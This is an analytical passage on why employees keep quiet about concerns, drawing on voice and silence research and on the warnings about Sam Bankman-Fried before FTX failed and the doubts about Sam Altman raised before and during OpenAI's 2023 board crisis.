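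The theory also casts doubt on the interviews. Knoll and colleagues explain that people can usually describe an implicit belief if someone asks, but do not notice it influencing them. In that case, an employee who says "I was afraid for my job" may be giving the most presentable explanation for a habit. A questionnaire about beliefs avoids part of this problem because people don't have to explain why they kept quiet, but it still relies on their own reports of how often they did. When Glassenberg gave people a written scenario and asked what they would do, their implicit beliefs did not predict their answers, though Glassenberg decided afterwards that the scenario had measured helpfulness more than voice.

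### Speaking often and still holding back

Much of what the interviewees feared relates to psychological safety, which Edmondson defined in a 1999 study of work teams as a shared belief that the team is safe for interpersonal risk-taking. In an interview for the Federal Judicial Center, she described an interpersonal risk as "anything that might lead to others not thinking well of you," such as admitting that one needs help. An engineer who is certain of keeping their job could therefore still feel unsafe raising a concern if colleagues would take it as disloyalty.

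Employees who speak up often may also hold back often. *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work* (Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan, 2021) combined the results of earlier research (162 papers, according to Psych Safety's article of the same name) and then surveyed employees repeatedly over six months. It found that how often people spoke up and how often they deliberately held back were, in Research Square's words, "virtually independent." *Antecedents and consequences of organisational silence* (Vakola and Bouradas, 2005) had measured silence and voice as two ends of one continuum, which assumes that people who speak up a lot hold little back.

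An engineer either raises a particular concern or keeps quiet about it, but over a year of many concerns and ideas, someone who speaks up often can also withhold more than someone who rarely speaks. One engineer may send in a suggestion every week and never mention the executive, while a quieter colleague makes two suggestions and hides nothing.

Sherf and colleagues also found that voice depends more on perceived impact, the belief that one's input can change something, while silence depends more on psychological safety. A company that acts on suggestions and publicizes the results may therefore get more suggestions without hearing the worries that people are keeping to themselves, so the number of suggestions is a poor measure of candor.

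The division is a matter of degree. Ten of the 40 people in the 2003 interviews kept quiet partly because they thought speaking was futile, and the worked example shows why that is reasonable. Suppose the engineer gains 30 for being right only if managers act on the warning, and they act on one valid warning in three. The average gain falls to 10, and the threshold for speaking rises from 25% to 50%. A company with unresponsive managers would miss every concern between those two thresholds, even if its employees were no more afraid.

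Burned-out employees also tend to keep quiet. Sherf and colleagues found that burnout is more strongly linked to silence than to voice. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice*, a meta-analysis of 84 studies with 34,975 participants, found an overall correlation of 0.36 between burnout and keeping quiet, counting both more silence and less voice. That accounts for about 13% of the differences between people. Worn-out people may not bother to speak, but holding things in may also wear people out, and the correlation doesn't show which comes first.

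### How managers treat people who speak

Interviews can show what employees expect from their managers, but not whether those expectations are accurate. *Voice Echoes* (Nieberle and Fladerer, 2025) reviews research on what happens after someone speaks up. It distinguishes promotive voice, which offers ideas for improvement, from prohibitive voice, which points to something harmful. Prohibitive voice may be riskier, because listeners become defensive and overlook the speaker's good intentions. Morrison's 2023 review of the field, as summarized by Psych Safety, reports that raising concerns makes people more anxious, while offering ideas makes them proud. Early warnings are prohibitive almost by definition, so a study showing that managers welcome suggestions is weak evidence of how they would receive a warning.

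In 2012, Ethan Burris drew a related distinction between challenging voice, which aims to change or unsettle accepted practices, and supportive voice, which aims to preserve them. He found that managers rated employees who challenged them as worse performers than those who supported them, and were less inclined to endorse the challengers' ideas. Managers tended to see challengers as more threatening and less loyal. The interviewees' fear of being labeled therefore has some basis, although a poor opinion is only the first step in the decline they imagined.

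Onlookers can improve or worsen the outcome for an employee who speaks up. Nieberle and Fladerer describe how a manager who feels threatened may reject a concern, which lowers the speaker's status with colleagues. They also describe colleagues who admire the speaker and think more highly of that person afterwards. It is hard to say which is more common. The reviewers complain that researchers often don't make clear who rated the speaking up and who heard it, and that they use "endorsement" for many different responses by managers.

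Employees are right about public embarrassment, at least. Maryland Smith's *Have Something To Say?* (2021) describes research by Subra Tangirala and colleagues showing that managers want to hear ideas and concerns one-on-one because they want to save face. The engineer would do well to speak privately, which is safest for the speaker, but this also makes it harder to pool concerns.

The immediate manager seems to matter more than the company's general atmosphere. In the Portuguese survey, teams that rated their manager as more open to concerns reported less silence out of resignation (a coefficient of −0.75) and less out of fear (−0.49). A company-wide climate that favored speaking up had a weaker link with silence out of resignation (−0.19) and no clear link with silence out of fear. These are correlations, and because the same employees rated both their manager and their own silence, someone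 who dislikes a manager may have marked both harshly. *The Bridge*, published by the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, cites other supporting research that links supervisors' hostility to less speaking up later on.

It also matters who hears the concern. *Voice Flows to and around Leaders* (Detert, Burris and colleagues, 2013) used data from 801 employees and their managers in 93 units of nine North American credit unions. Units did better when more people, from inside or outside the unit, took ideas and problems to its leader. They did worse when employees spoke up more to coworkers, who had little power to change anything. The direction of cause is uncertain, because staff in a struggling unit have more to complain about. But the result fits the 26 interviewees who said that their colleagues already knew. In workplaces like theirs, people may well have compared evidence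 with each other without telling the person who could act on it.

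## The warnings about Sam Bankman-Fried before FTX failed

Some of the people who distrusted Sam Bankman-Fried did warn someone who could act. In 2018 they described him as dishonest and reckless to leading figures in effective altruism, a social movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do the most good. His companies collapsed in November 2022, and more than $8 billion of customers' money was gone. A jury later convicted him of fraud.

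Bankman-Fried started Alameda Research, which traded cryptocurrencies, in the autumn of 2017, and FTX, an exchange that held its customers' money, in the spring of 2019. Alameda had close ties to the effective altruism movement from the start. Its co-founder, Tara Mac Aulay, had been chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main charities, and according to Prospect, Bankman-Fried recruited young traders who were also effective altruists. One donor from the movement invested $6 million, and another lent cryptocurrency worth $110 million. The accusers, the accused and the people who heard the accusations therefore mostly knew one another.

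### From walkout to bankruptcy

TIME's *Effective Altruist Leaders Were Repeatedly Warned About Sam Bankman-Fried* is the fullest public account of Alameda's first year. It draws on documents from that period and interviews with seven people, several of them anonymous. By early 2018, some staff had realized they did not know how much money the firm had. Naia Bouscal, then a software engineer there, told TIME that Alameda had no clear record of its trades.

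In early April, four executives called Bankman-Fried into a conference room in Berkeley, California. In a document prepared for the meeting, they accused him of gross negligence, misreporting numbers and not telling investors about poor results, and wrote that he would lie for his own gain. They offered to buy him out if he resigned and said they would quit if he didn't. He refused the next day. The rest of the management team, four people, then resigned, and about half of the 30 employees left too. Mac Aulay, an Australian, soon had to leave the country because her visa depended on the job.

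Around the time of the confrontation and in the months after, Mac Aulay and others spoke to William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism; Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who later ran Bankman-Fried's grantmaking fund; and Holden Karnofsky, co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. According to four people who knew about these conversations, Mac Aulay said that Bankman-Fried was untrustworthy, that he had taken sole ownership of the firm after promising to share it, and that he had inappropriate relationships with subordinates.

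Bankman-Fried also sat on the board of the Centre's American arm. Semafor's *Effective Altruism group debated Sam Bankman-Fried's ethics in 2018* (2022) reports, citing one person who knew about the discussions, that the trustees considered the allegations in 2018 and took no action. TIME saw emails in which senior figures were debating his place on the board by the end of 2018. One of them wrote that MacAskill had dismissed their worries as "rumor."

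Bankman-Fried left the board in 2019. MacAskill (2024) gives a fairly ordinary explanation in *Personal reflections on FTX*. MacAskill had asked an investor close to the dispute whether Bankman-Fried should go, and the investor saw no need. An employee of the Centre later suggested a change because Bankman-Fried brought no special skills to the board and because the Centre now employed former Alameda staff who were unhappy with him. He was also increasingly busy and agreed to step down.

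Prosecutors date the fraud from 2019, after the walkout. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, run by Beckstead with MacAskill as an unpaid adviser, gave more than $160 million to effective altruist causes in under nine months. In November, the news site CoinDesk reported that too much of Alameda's balance sheet was FTT, a token that FTX itself had created (Fortune, 2022). The Future Fund's staff resigned within days. In *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they had fundamental questions about the legitimacy of the business that had paid for their grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy on November 11 (ABI, 2023).

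### Heard and discounted

The warnings of 2018 reached influential people, who seem to have done little about them. Two people told TIME that leaders had treated the dispute as "he said-she said," and others said that leaders put it down to ordinary start-up quarrels. Neither reaction was absurd, since founders often fall out, and people who have just lost a fight over a company have reasons to speak badly of the winner.

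A listener who can't tell which side is right still has more reason to worry than before. Suppose that 2% of cryptocurrency founders will commit a major fraud, and that half the staff walks out complaining of dishonesty at 30% of those founders' companies and at 3% of the others. With these invented numbers, a walkout raises the chance of a major fraud from 2% to 17%. The listener can reasonably conclude that the founder is probably not a fraud, but should still check before taking his money or praising him in public.

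The people with the best evidence were also easy to doubt. A senior member of the movement told TIME that some leaders distrusted Mac Aulay because of internal politics during her time at the Centre. Bouscal wrote in the comments on Beckstead and colleagues' announcement that she had told at least a handful of people at the time that Bankman-Fried belonged in a jail cell. She thinks they assumed she was exaggerating, which she calls fair because she was traumatized and probably came across as unreliable. Her evidence came from working closely with him, which also caused the distress that made her less convincing.

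The evidence was ambiguous. Bouscal told TIME that Alameda kept its firm capital and trading capital in a single pool. One commenter on MacAskill's post called this a badge of fraud. Another replied that a firm trading its own money doesn't normally separate the two, so the pool suggested incompetence at most. In 2018 there were no FTX customers whose money Alameda could misuse.

Accounts also differ on what the listeners heard. MacAskill recalls people describing Bankman-Fried as reckless, uninterested in management, bad at handling conflict and always inclined to double down. Those are complaints about competence and appetite for risk, whereas TIME's sources say they complained about his honesty. The difference matters because beneficiaries can plan for a reckless donor losing the money, but they can't rely on anything a dishonest donor tells them about where it comes from.

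Bouscal told TIME that she was with Mac Aulay in an airport in late 2018 while Mac Aulay spoke to MacAskill by phone. She recalled that MacAskill sided with Bankman-Fried and "basically threatened" Mac Aulay. On a podcast in 2024, MacAskill said he remembered no threat and remembered the conversation being about a different matter. He said he had since contacted the person concerned, who agreed that the conversation had been heated but didn't think he had meant to intimidate. Nobody has published a record of the call.

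By 2021, the accounts people passed on had lost much of their detail. That year Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, asked people he regarded as leaders of the movement whether Bankman-Fried broke agreements. He heard that early Alameda had been "a hard breakup" and that the people who left felt cheated, but nothing about a broken agreement or poor control of money. He tentatively decided that Bankman-Fried kept his word. Oliver Habryka, whose organization Lightcone had taken money from the Future Fund, was surprised to read this, because almost everyone he had spoken to had told him to assume that Bankman-Fried lied far more than most people.

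### Concerns that people kept to themselves

One early Alameda employee who saw Bankman-Fried's behavior and said nothing told TIME that his standing in the movement and his closeness to MacAskill discouraged people from speaking against him, particularly if they hoped to work for the movement's organizations. Someone who did warn others said Bankman-Fried had openly threatened them, saying he could destroy them because the movement's leaders would believe him. Kerry Vaughan, who had friends at Alameda, wrote just after the collapse that he had not raised the matter sooner because he feared making powerful enemies.

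The people who confided in Habryka also seemed afraid that Bankman-Fried would identify them, and they asked for confidentiality before giving any details. Habryka later suspected that he had agreed to too much confidentiality, because it limited what he could tell anyone else.

Funding also made people cautious. Habryka believes he criticized Bankman-Fried less than he should have because he had accepted the grant, although he had planned to take the money and still speak freely. Rob Bensinger, another commenter, proposed that grantees publicly state their reservations on the day they accept a grant. Accepting it would then not imply endorsement, and a funder who punished critics would have to do so publicly. Geoffrey Miller, a third commenter, thought it unrealistic to expect a funder to tolerate this. Bensinger replied that his organization had often publicly criticized its largest funder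 and did not think this had hurt its chances of further grants. How safe such criticism is depends largely on the funder, and grantees most need to criticize the vindictive ones.

Severance agreements probably mattered less than people first thought. Vaughan wrote that most people who left Alameda had signed non-disclosure agreements in exchange for severance pay. A former employee replied anonymously that their agreement had no non-disparagement clause and that they were pretty sure nobody's did. A second, who had helped negotiate the terms, said the same. Vaughan had relied partly on Bouscal, who then checked her records and found that the two sides had argued over a non-disclosure term. She concluded that she had probably misremembered and that the negotiators had removed it. She had declined to sign the agreement partly because she thought it contained the clause. People can be affected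 by a restriction that they wrongly believe exists, and an employer could prevent that by telling departing staff plainly what they are free to say.

That exchange also showed how hard it is to be both anonymous and believable. The first anonymous writer offered the phrase "wireless mouse," which meant something only to people who had worked at Alameda, and Bouscal confirmed under her own username that it was genuine. The phrase could work only once, because anyone could now copy it. The second writer's statement was believable because it described helping to negotiate the severance terms, but Bouscal pointed out that this detail narrowed the author down to one of two people.

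### Pieces that nobody put together

In the comments on MacAskill's post, a commenter called "Jonas V" described doubts about FTX unrelated to the 2018 quarrel. He knew of warnings that FTX was spending its dollars recklessly, partly on buying its own tokens to prop up their price, and of concerns that Bankman-Fried's business practices were risky throughout 2021. Some people had argued for leaving "FTX" out of the Future Fund's name.

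He had told one person about all of this. That person was not alarmed and had forgotten most of it when he checked later. He tried to arrange more conversations, but people were busy, not interested or worried about sharing sensitive information. He thinks several people "had pieces of the puzzle" but failed to connect them or see what they meant. He also says that he didn't try hard enough, and that it is still unclear what anyone should have done.

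Nobody had the job of collecting the separate concerns about Bankman-Fried. Jonas V had taken some concerns to the movement's community health team, which he says lacked resources. Another commenter, Ben Millwood, thought that team handled problems between people and wouldn't have expected it to judge how someone ran a business. The Centre had set up formal checks on donors after the US government indicted another cryptocurrency donor, and an outside firm researched everyone who gave more than $20,000 a year. Such a firm can look up lawsuits and company records, but it won't learn what a donor's former colleagues say about him unless somebody tells it.

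In July 2022 a member of a private Slack channel for the movement's senior figures told the others that a government employee had been surprised to find Bankman-Fried associated with a charity, given his reputation for breaking the law. Lewis-Kraus (2022) reported the message in the New Yorker. Its writer treated the reputation as a public relations risk, rather than as a reason to ask whether Bankman-Fried was breaking the law, and assumed that people who worked on public relations full-time were already dealing with it. This assumption is very close to the volunteer's dilemma, in which each witness expects another to act.

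Habryka also knew that Bankman-Fried lived in one of the most expensive properties in the Bahamas, even as articles described his cheap car and beanbag bed. Habryka messaged a few people to say so. MacAskill had visited the building and asked Nishad Singh, an FTX executive, about the luxury. Singh said that suitable housing was scarce, and MacAskill believed him. Singh later pleaded guilty to taking part in the fraud.

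It is far from certain that pooling the warnings would have exposed FTX. Suppose everyone began with a 1.3% chance that customers would lose their money, and someone gathered four independent clues, each twice as likely at a company in serious trouble as at a sound one. The chance would rise to 17%. But an honest collector would also have counted the signs in FTX's favor. Jonas V mentions that it survived a crash in the cryptocurrency market, received money from the investment firm Sequoia, and passed an audit. If each of these was half as likely at a company in serious trouble, the chance falls back to 2.6%. Pooling would have raised the alarm only if someone had recognized that these signs were weak evidence. Prosecutors accused Bankman-Fried of using customers' money to cover Alameda's losses, so the fraud may be why FTX survived the crash.

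### A forecast made in advance

According to his prediction logs, Jonas V also estimated in November 2021 that there was a 10% annual risk of FTX's customers losing their funds, and he lowered this to 5% in March 2022. FTX failed about a year after his first estimate. He had expected any loss of funds to come from hacks or investment losses, not fraud.

He had first misremembered his forecast. His original comment said the 10% was the chance that FTX's investors and the Future Fund would lose money, and specifically excluded customers. When a reader objected that this risk was normal for a two-year-old start-up, he checked the logs and found that he had in fact predicted customer losses. Hindsight bias would have led him to exaggerate his foresight, but he remembered a weaker warning than the one in the logs.

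The forecast led to little action, even by Jonas V, who made it and lost some of his savings in the bankruptcy. Someone who faces a 10% annual risk of losing a whole deposit needs to earn about 11% a year on it just to break even, so on his own figures, moving the money would probably have been sensible.

The forecasting site Metaculus hosted a question on whether FTX would, before 2023, fail to return customers' money or cryptocurrency when they asked for it. The question, *Will FTX default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* (2021), opened on May 24, 2021 and closed to forecasts on March 22, 2022. Its page shows 39 forecasters and a community prediction of 2%, with a range of 1% to 5%. MacAskill gives the March 2022 figure as 1.3%. The question resolved as "yes" on November 14, 2022.

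The two forecasts cover different periods. Jonas V's annual risk of 5% comes to about 3.9% over the nine months or so that remained of 2022, which is three times MacAskill's figure for the crowd and twice the figure on the page. The collapse therefore favors Jonas V over the crowd by a factor of two or three, which is slight evidence that he was the better forecaster but no evidence that 3.9% was the right number. By March, he and the crowd would also have given nearly the same practical answer, that FTX would most likely be fine.

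The crowd also ranked the exchanges poorly, rating FTX less likely to default than Binance or Coinbase. Metaculus' *Will Binance default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* shows 5% for FTX's larger rival, and Metaculus' *Will Coinbase default on an obligation to hand over their users' assets* shows 3%.

MacAskill counts the 1.3% forecast as evidence against prediction markets. Bensinger objected that Metaculus is a poll of its users, not a market, and Millwood replied that it is more than a poll because it scores users on accuracy. Either way, a crowd forecast can combine only what its members know and choose to enter. Nothing suggests that the people who left Alameda were among the 39 forecasters, and the question closed almost eight months before the collapse, so the forecast could not reflect anything that leaked after that.

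The chance to make money didn't get people to share what they knew either. Ben West, another former Alameda employee, asked whether anyone had profited from the 10% forecast, and Jonas V didn't think so. The best available bet against FTX's token required keeping money on Binance, which was risky and expensive. Jonas V knew of people who closely followed the news about the balance sheet and withdrew everything a couple of days before FTX collapsed. This protected them but didn't warn anyone else. After the collapse, traders did bet on related scandals, as *Mantic Monday* describes.

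### The case for those who were warned

TIME reports that none of the people who raised concerns in 2018 and 2019 claims to have alleged a specific crime or foreseen fraud on this scale. One early employee told the magazine that there had been no "smoking gun." The fraud that prosecutors charged Bankman-Fried with began after the walkout, and three executives who had pleaded guilty testified at his trial that only they and Bankman-Fried knew of it. A leader who took every warning in 2018 seriously would have learned that he was untrustworthy, but could not have known that he would later take customers' deposits.

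Professionals with more access and more money at stake also missed the fraud. Sequoia invested, and FTX obtained an audit. MacAskill has since concluded that venture capitalists are bad at detecting fraud because it is often not in their interest to do so, so their approval should have reassured him less than it did. Some professionals were not simply deceived. A court-appointed examiner concluded that one of FTX's outside law firms had "closely intersected" with its improper operations, according to ABA Journal's *Fenwick & West 'closely intersected' with FTX's improper operations and management*. The examiner found no evidence that FTX's general counsel knew of the wrongdoing.

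MacAskill's most persuasive point is that the doubters changed their minds. The investor he trusted most kept money in Alameda after the dispute, though less than before. During 2022, people with old grievances against Bankman-Fried advised the Future Fund, took its grants, traded on FTX or kept a large share of their wealth there. People with job offers from the FTX Foundation asked some of those who had left Alameda for advice, and as far as MacAskill knows, nobody they asked advised against accepting. One of the most hostile told him after the collapse that they had been as surprised as anyone. Several people who had left Alameda or reduced their investment checked a draft of these paragraphs and said it was accurate.

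A commenter called this evidence worthless, because people who stayed friendly with FTX kept their access to its money. That objection is fair for the grants and advisory roles, but it doesn't explain why someone who secretly thought Bankman-Fried was a crook would leave their own savings with him.

Another former employee explained the change in a private document that MacAskill quotes with permission. This person had left in 2018 expecting Alameda to blow up and thinking FTX was a bad idea. After both did spectacularly well, saying anything worse than that Bankman-Fried played hardball and was miserable to work for would have seemed like a failure to learn from events. The former employee had "conceded epistemic defeat." If others felt the same, much of the silence in 2022 came from sincere doubt about their earlier judgment rather than fear. As in an informational cascade, promising these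 people anonymity would not have made them speak.

But they may have conceded too much. They had believed both that Alameda would fail and that Bankman-Fried was dishonest. Alameda's success disproved the first belief but was little evidence against the second, since dishonest people can also make money, at least for a time. Because they had held the two beliefs together, the failed prediction also discredited their accurate judgment of his character. Someone recording a concern would do better to write down what they saw separately from what they expect to happen as a result.

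Early employees also dispute parts of the published story. In one account, which a commenter traced to Michael Lewis's book *Going Infinite* and a columnist's summary of it, the managers left because Bankman-Fried refused to tell investors about $4 million that Alameda had misplaced. West, who took part in the resignations, looked up the agenda for the meeting and found no mention of this. His own complaint was that Bankman-Fried was a bad chief executive who never prepared for their meetings and played video games during them. The first anonymous employee rejected Vaughan's claim that Bankman-Fried had used his legal ownership to cheat colleagues out of their shares, while Bouscal thought it overstated but basically right. People seem to have walked out over several different grievances, and they would naturally have given different warnings.

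### What the investigations covered

Effective Ventures, the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and several sister projects, hired the law firm Mintz to investigate its relationship with FTX. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed tens of thousands of messages and documents. The charity announced in *EV updates* (Robinson, 2023) that Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures knew of the criminal fraud. Halperin (2023), a former federal prosecutor who led the investigation, confirmed this and noted that the trial testimony was consistent with it.

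The charity published no further details. Robinson explained that publishing more could expose people who had spoken in confidence and could waive legal privileges, and he acknowledged that knowledge of a crime was not the only concern. The finding is good evidence against a cover-up of the fraud, but it doesn't settle whether leaders responded sensibly to people who told them that a major donor lied. In *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures*, the charity's head later conceded that the charity had made mistakes that hurt the community, and repeated Mintz's finding.

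The investigation also delayed other testimony. MacAskill had a post ready by March 2023, but Mintz strongly opposed publishing it because it might influence other witnesses. His own lawyers had earlier advised him to stay silent. He did not publish his account until April 2024, so TIME's version went about a year without a detailed reply from him.

A British regulator, the Charity Commission, held a separate inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK and was satisfied that the trustees had acted quickly to protect the charity's assets and resolve conflicts of interest. The inquiry dealt with the risk to those assets, the trustees' legal duties and the charity's governance, rather than who had ignored whom in 2018 (Gledhill, 2024, *The Charity Commission has concluded its inquiry into Effective Ventures Foundation UK*). It did note a "lack of clarity" about whether trustees with links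 to FTX were acting for the charity or for the FTX Foundation at any given time, according to Protos' *Probe finds Effective Ventures charity acted 'diligently' after FTX collapse*. Anyone who took a concern about Bankman-Fried to such a trustee might therefore also have been taking it to his foundation.

### What one collapse can establish

The emails, the planning document and the prediction logs all predate the collapse, so they establish that people had serious doubts about Bankman-Fried and that some of those doubts reached influential listeners. Most of the other evidence comes from people looking back, often with reputations to protect. Even honest people made mistakes in their accounts, as Bouscal did about her contract and Jonas V did about his forecast. People study this case because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often a walkout or a 10% forecast is a false alarm.

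The FTX case also can't show that better listening would have prevented the losses. MacAskill thinks that pooling people's opinions of Bankman-Fried might have helped a bit, but that knowing FTX had no functioning board, no risk department and no chief financial officer would have helped much more. A vague doubt about Bankman-Fried's character would have been reason enough for a prospective grantee or employee to ask about these things, and no former colleague would have had to risk their career.

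If an inquiry had gone against Bankman-Fried, the leaders of the effective altruism movement could have refused his money and stopped vouching for him, but they could not have audited FTX or frozen its accounts. Semafor raises the argument that weighing such allegations was the job of journalists, regulators and the police. But the former employees whose warnings are on record took them mainly to philosophers and grantmakers.

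## OpenAI's board crisis and exit agreements, 2023 to 2024

In 2023, senior executives at OpenAI told directors about their doubts about the chief executive, Sam Altman. Unlike the people warned about Bankman-Fried, the directors had the power to dismiss him, and they did so on November 17. Four days later they agreed to take him back, and three of the four who had voted to dismiss him left the board. In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI had been making departing employees promise never to criticize the company or risk losing pay they had already earned.

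OpenAI was then a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit company. By the autumn of 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman; the company's president, Greg Brockman; its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever; and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. If Brockman backed Altman, removing Altman would take the votes of all four other members.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. He sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, and the case went to trial in spring 2026. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. Several of the people involved had to answer questions under oath about whether Altman had been honest with his board, though the dismissal didn't settle that question.

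### A year of waiting

Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, first took her complaints to Altman. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document dated September 30, 2022, in which Murati told him that constant panic was causing "chaos and churn." She asked him to raise his concerns with her directly so that she didn't hear of them from others. She later testified that her criticisms were "completely management related."

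Sutskever considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote and discussed it with Murati "for a long time," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In the October 2025 testimony published as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said that "planning" was the wrong word because removal had not been feasible. He was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam," which happened after several directors left in quick succession.

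On this account, Sutskever waited because he thought acting would achieve nothing, even though he had co-founded the company and sat on its board. Weak evidence and fear for his job did not hold him back. Even when someone is certain of a warning, voicing it isn't worthwhile if nobody will act on it.

Toner has said that two executives, identified in news reports as Murati and Sutskever, told the directors, mostly in October 2023, about experiences with Altman that they had not felt comfortable sharing before. ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims 'toxic atmosphere' and 'outright lying' prompted Altman coup* quotes her as saying that they saw "no point in giving him feedback."

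Sutskever and Murati both played down their part for a time. In 2024 Sutskever's lawyer called it "categorically false" that he had approached the board. Murati's lawyer said it was "flat wrong" that she had gone to the board to get Altman fired, and she told staff that she had only given feedback to directors who asked for it, and that Altman already knew all of it. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a forum post that checks Toner's claims one by one, quotes these statements and reasonably treats the matter as one person's word against another's. Later testimony mostly supports Toner. According to Fortune (2026), she testified that Sutskever's decision to confide in her was a starting point for the dismissal. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had described the problem to the independent directors and thought they should dismiss Altman.

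### Fifty-two pages, mostly from one colleague

After some of these conversations, an independent director, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He said he had tried to build a picture out of many small pieces of evidence. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak and thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he knew about them.

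Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, so the directors had less independent evidence than 52 pages might suggest. Similarly, five employees who repeat one lawyer's rumour provide only one piece of evidence. Screenshots are better than rumour because they preserve what people wrote, but whoever selects them can still give a misleading impression.

One section of the memo concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, and OpenAI's deployment safety board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. According to the memo, Altman had misled Murati about whether another executive, Jason Kwon, thought the model needed a review. Sutskever could have checked this by asking Kwon, but he never did, and he testified that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the review. Murati has since sworn that Altman falsely told her the legal department had decided no review was necessary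 (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*).

Another claim in the memo has held up worse. It said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behavior. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from the executive Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not check it with Lightcap. Toner later said publicly that Y Combinator had fired Altman. Its co-founder Paul Graham replied that it had only asked him to choose between running Y Combinator and running OpenAI's new for-profit company. An error like this gives skeptics a reason to doubt the rest of a memo, including the accurate parts.

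The memo also suggested people for the directors to talk to. Sutskever doesn't know whether anyone did, and it hadn't occurred to him to speak to them himself. He now calls secondhand knowledge "an invitation for further investigation" and says the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

Questioning colleagues, however, could have alerted Altman. Toner says the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers because they expected him to do everything he could to stop them. The deposition names six colleagues who might have confirmed or corrected parts of the memo. If each had a 10% chance of alerting Altman, questioning all six would have carried a 47% chance of a leak. Questioning only Kwon would have carried a 10% chance and tested the claim about the safety review.

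The directors could check some things against their own experience. In October Toner had published a paper that criticized OpenAI, and Altman wanted her off the board. The New York Times reported that he told other directors that McCauley also wanted Toner removed. When they asked McCauley, she said it was "absolutely false." A single conversation could not have revealed the discrepancy, but a few people found it by comparing notes. The reports rely on anonymous sources, and Altman has said he "very significantly" disagrees with Toner's recollection of events.

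### A reason that was hard to make public

The board announced that Altman had been "not consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, testified that he could not get clear answers from directors about their reasons, according to Courthouse News. Employees signed a letter complaining that the board had never provided any written evidence. The 52-page memo already existed by then, and Murati, who had supplied most of its screenshots, was the first to sign the letter. Sutskever thinks he probably showed her the finished memo but isn't sure. That same weekend, she texted Altman that the directors had taken her through all their reasons.

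Publishing the memo would have exposed Murati, whom the board had just appointed interim chief executive. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team that her conversations with the directors had contributed to the dismissal. Toner has also said that a company lawyer tried an "intimidation" tactic on her (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*).

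Examples might not have persuaded people anyway. Toner's best-known example is that the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released in November 2022. Altman replied that OpenAI had considered it a low-key research release, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that he had discussed release plans with the board. Employees reportedly bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports that Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, nonetheless testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about the lack of communication. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him.

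Toner also said that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI says it put the fund in his name temporarily, to save time, and that he had no personal financial interest in it. Toner's claim that he gave the board inaccurate information about safety processes is more serious, but she gave no details in the interview.

Several incidents that could each be explained away can still be significant evidence together, as the five employees' clues were. If 10% of chief executives habitually mislead their boards, and each of five independent incidents is 1.5 times as likely under one who does, the five together raise the probability that a chief executive is misleading the board to 46%. A board that depends on its chief executive for information can't do its job if it thinks there is a 46% chance that he misleads it, even though that isn't proof. McCauley testified to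 "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," Piedmont Exedra reports.

According to the forum post, a journalist could find at least five employees at almost any large company who would anonymously call their chief executive frightening or manipulative. That is a good reason to discount anonymous complaints, but sworn testimony from the former chief scientist and the former technology chief is much less common. The post gives more weight to a public statement by Geoffrey Irving, who worked for Altman for two years and said Altman was always nice to him but lied to him on various occasions.

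At the trial, Altman said there had been "misunderstandings" and that he "was not trying to deceive the board," according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He also criticized how the board had handled his removal. When Musk's lawyer told him that seven former OpenAI officials had called him untrustworthy, Altman answered that he believed he was honest, DW reports.

Most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. Murati and Sutskever now run companies that compete with OpenAI. But Sutskever held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, and he believed OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, so his most damaging statements went against his financial interest. On the weekend after the dismissal, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever opposed it and recalled that the other directors were much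 more supportive. The talks gave people a reason to suspect the directors' motives, but they are not evidence either way about whether Altman had misled the board.

### The letter for Altman's return

Within days, more than 750 employees, about 95% of the staff, had signed a letter threatening to join a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. This looks like a favorable judgment of Altman by the people who worked with him.

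But some of the signers had serious doubts about Altman. Sutskever signed the letter after writing the memo. Murati testified that Altman had sometimes been deceptive, but that she wanted him to stay and feared the company would fall apart. According to Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety, told the jury she had signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care less about safety. The signatures show what employees wanted to happen next, but they are poor evidence of how many trusted Altman.

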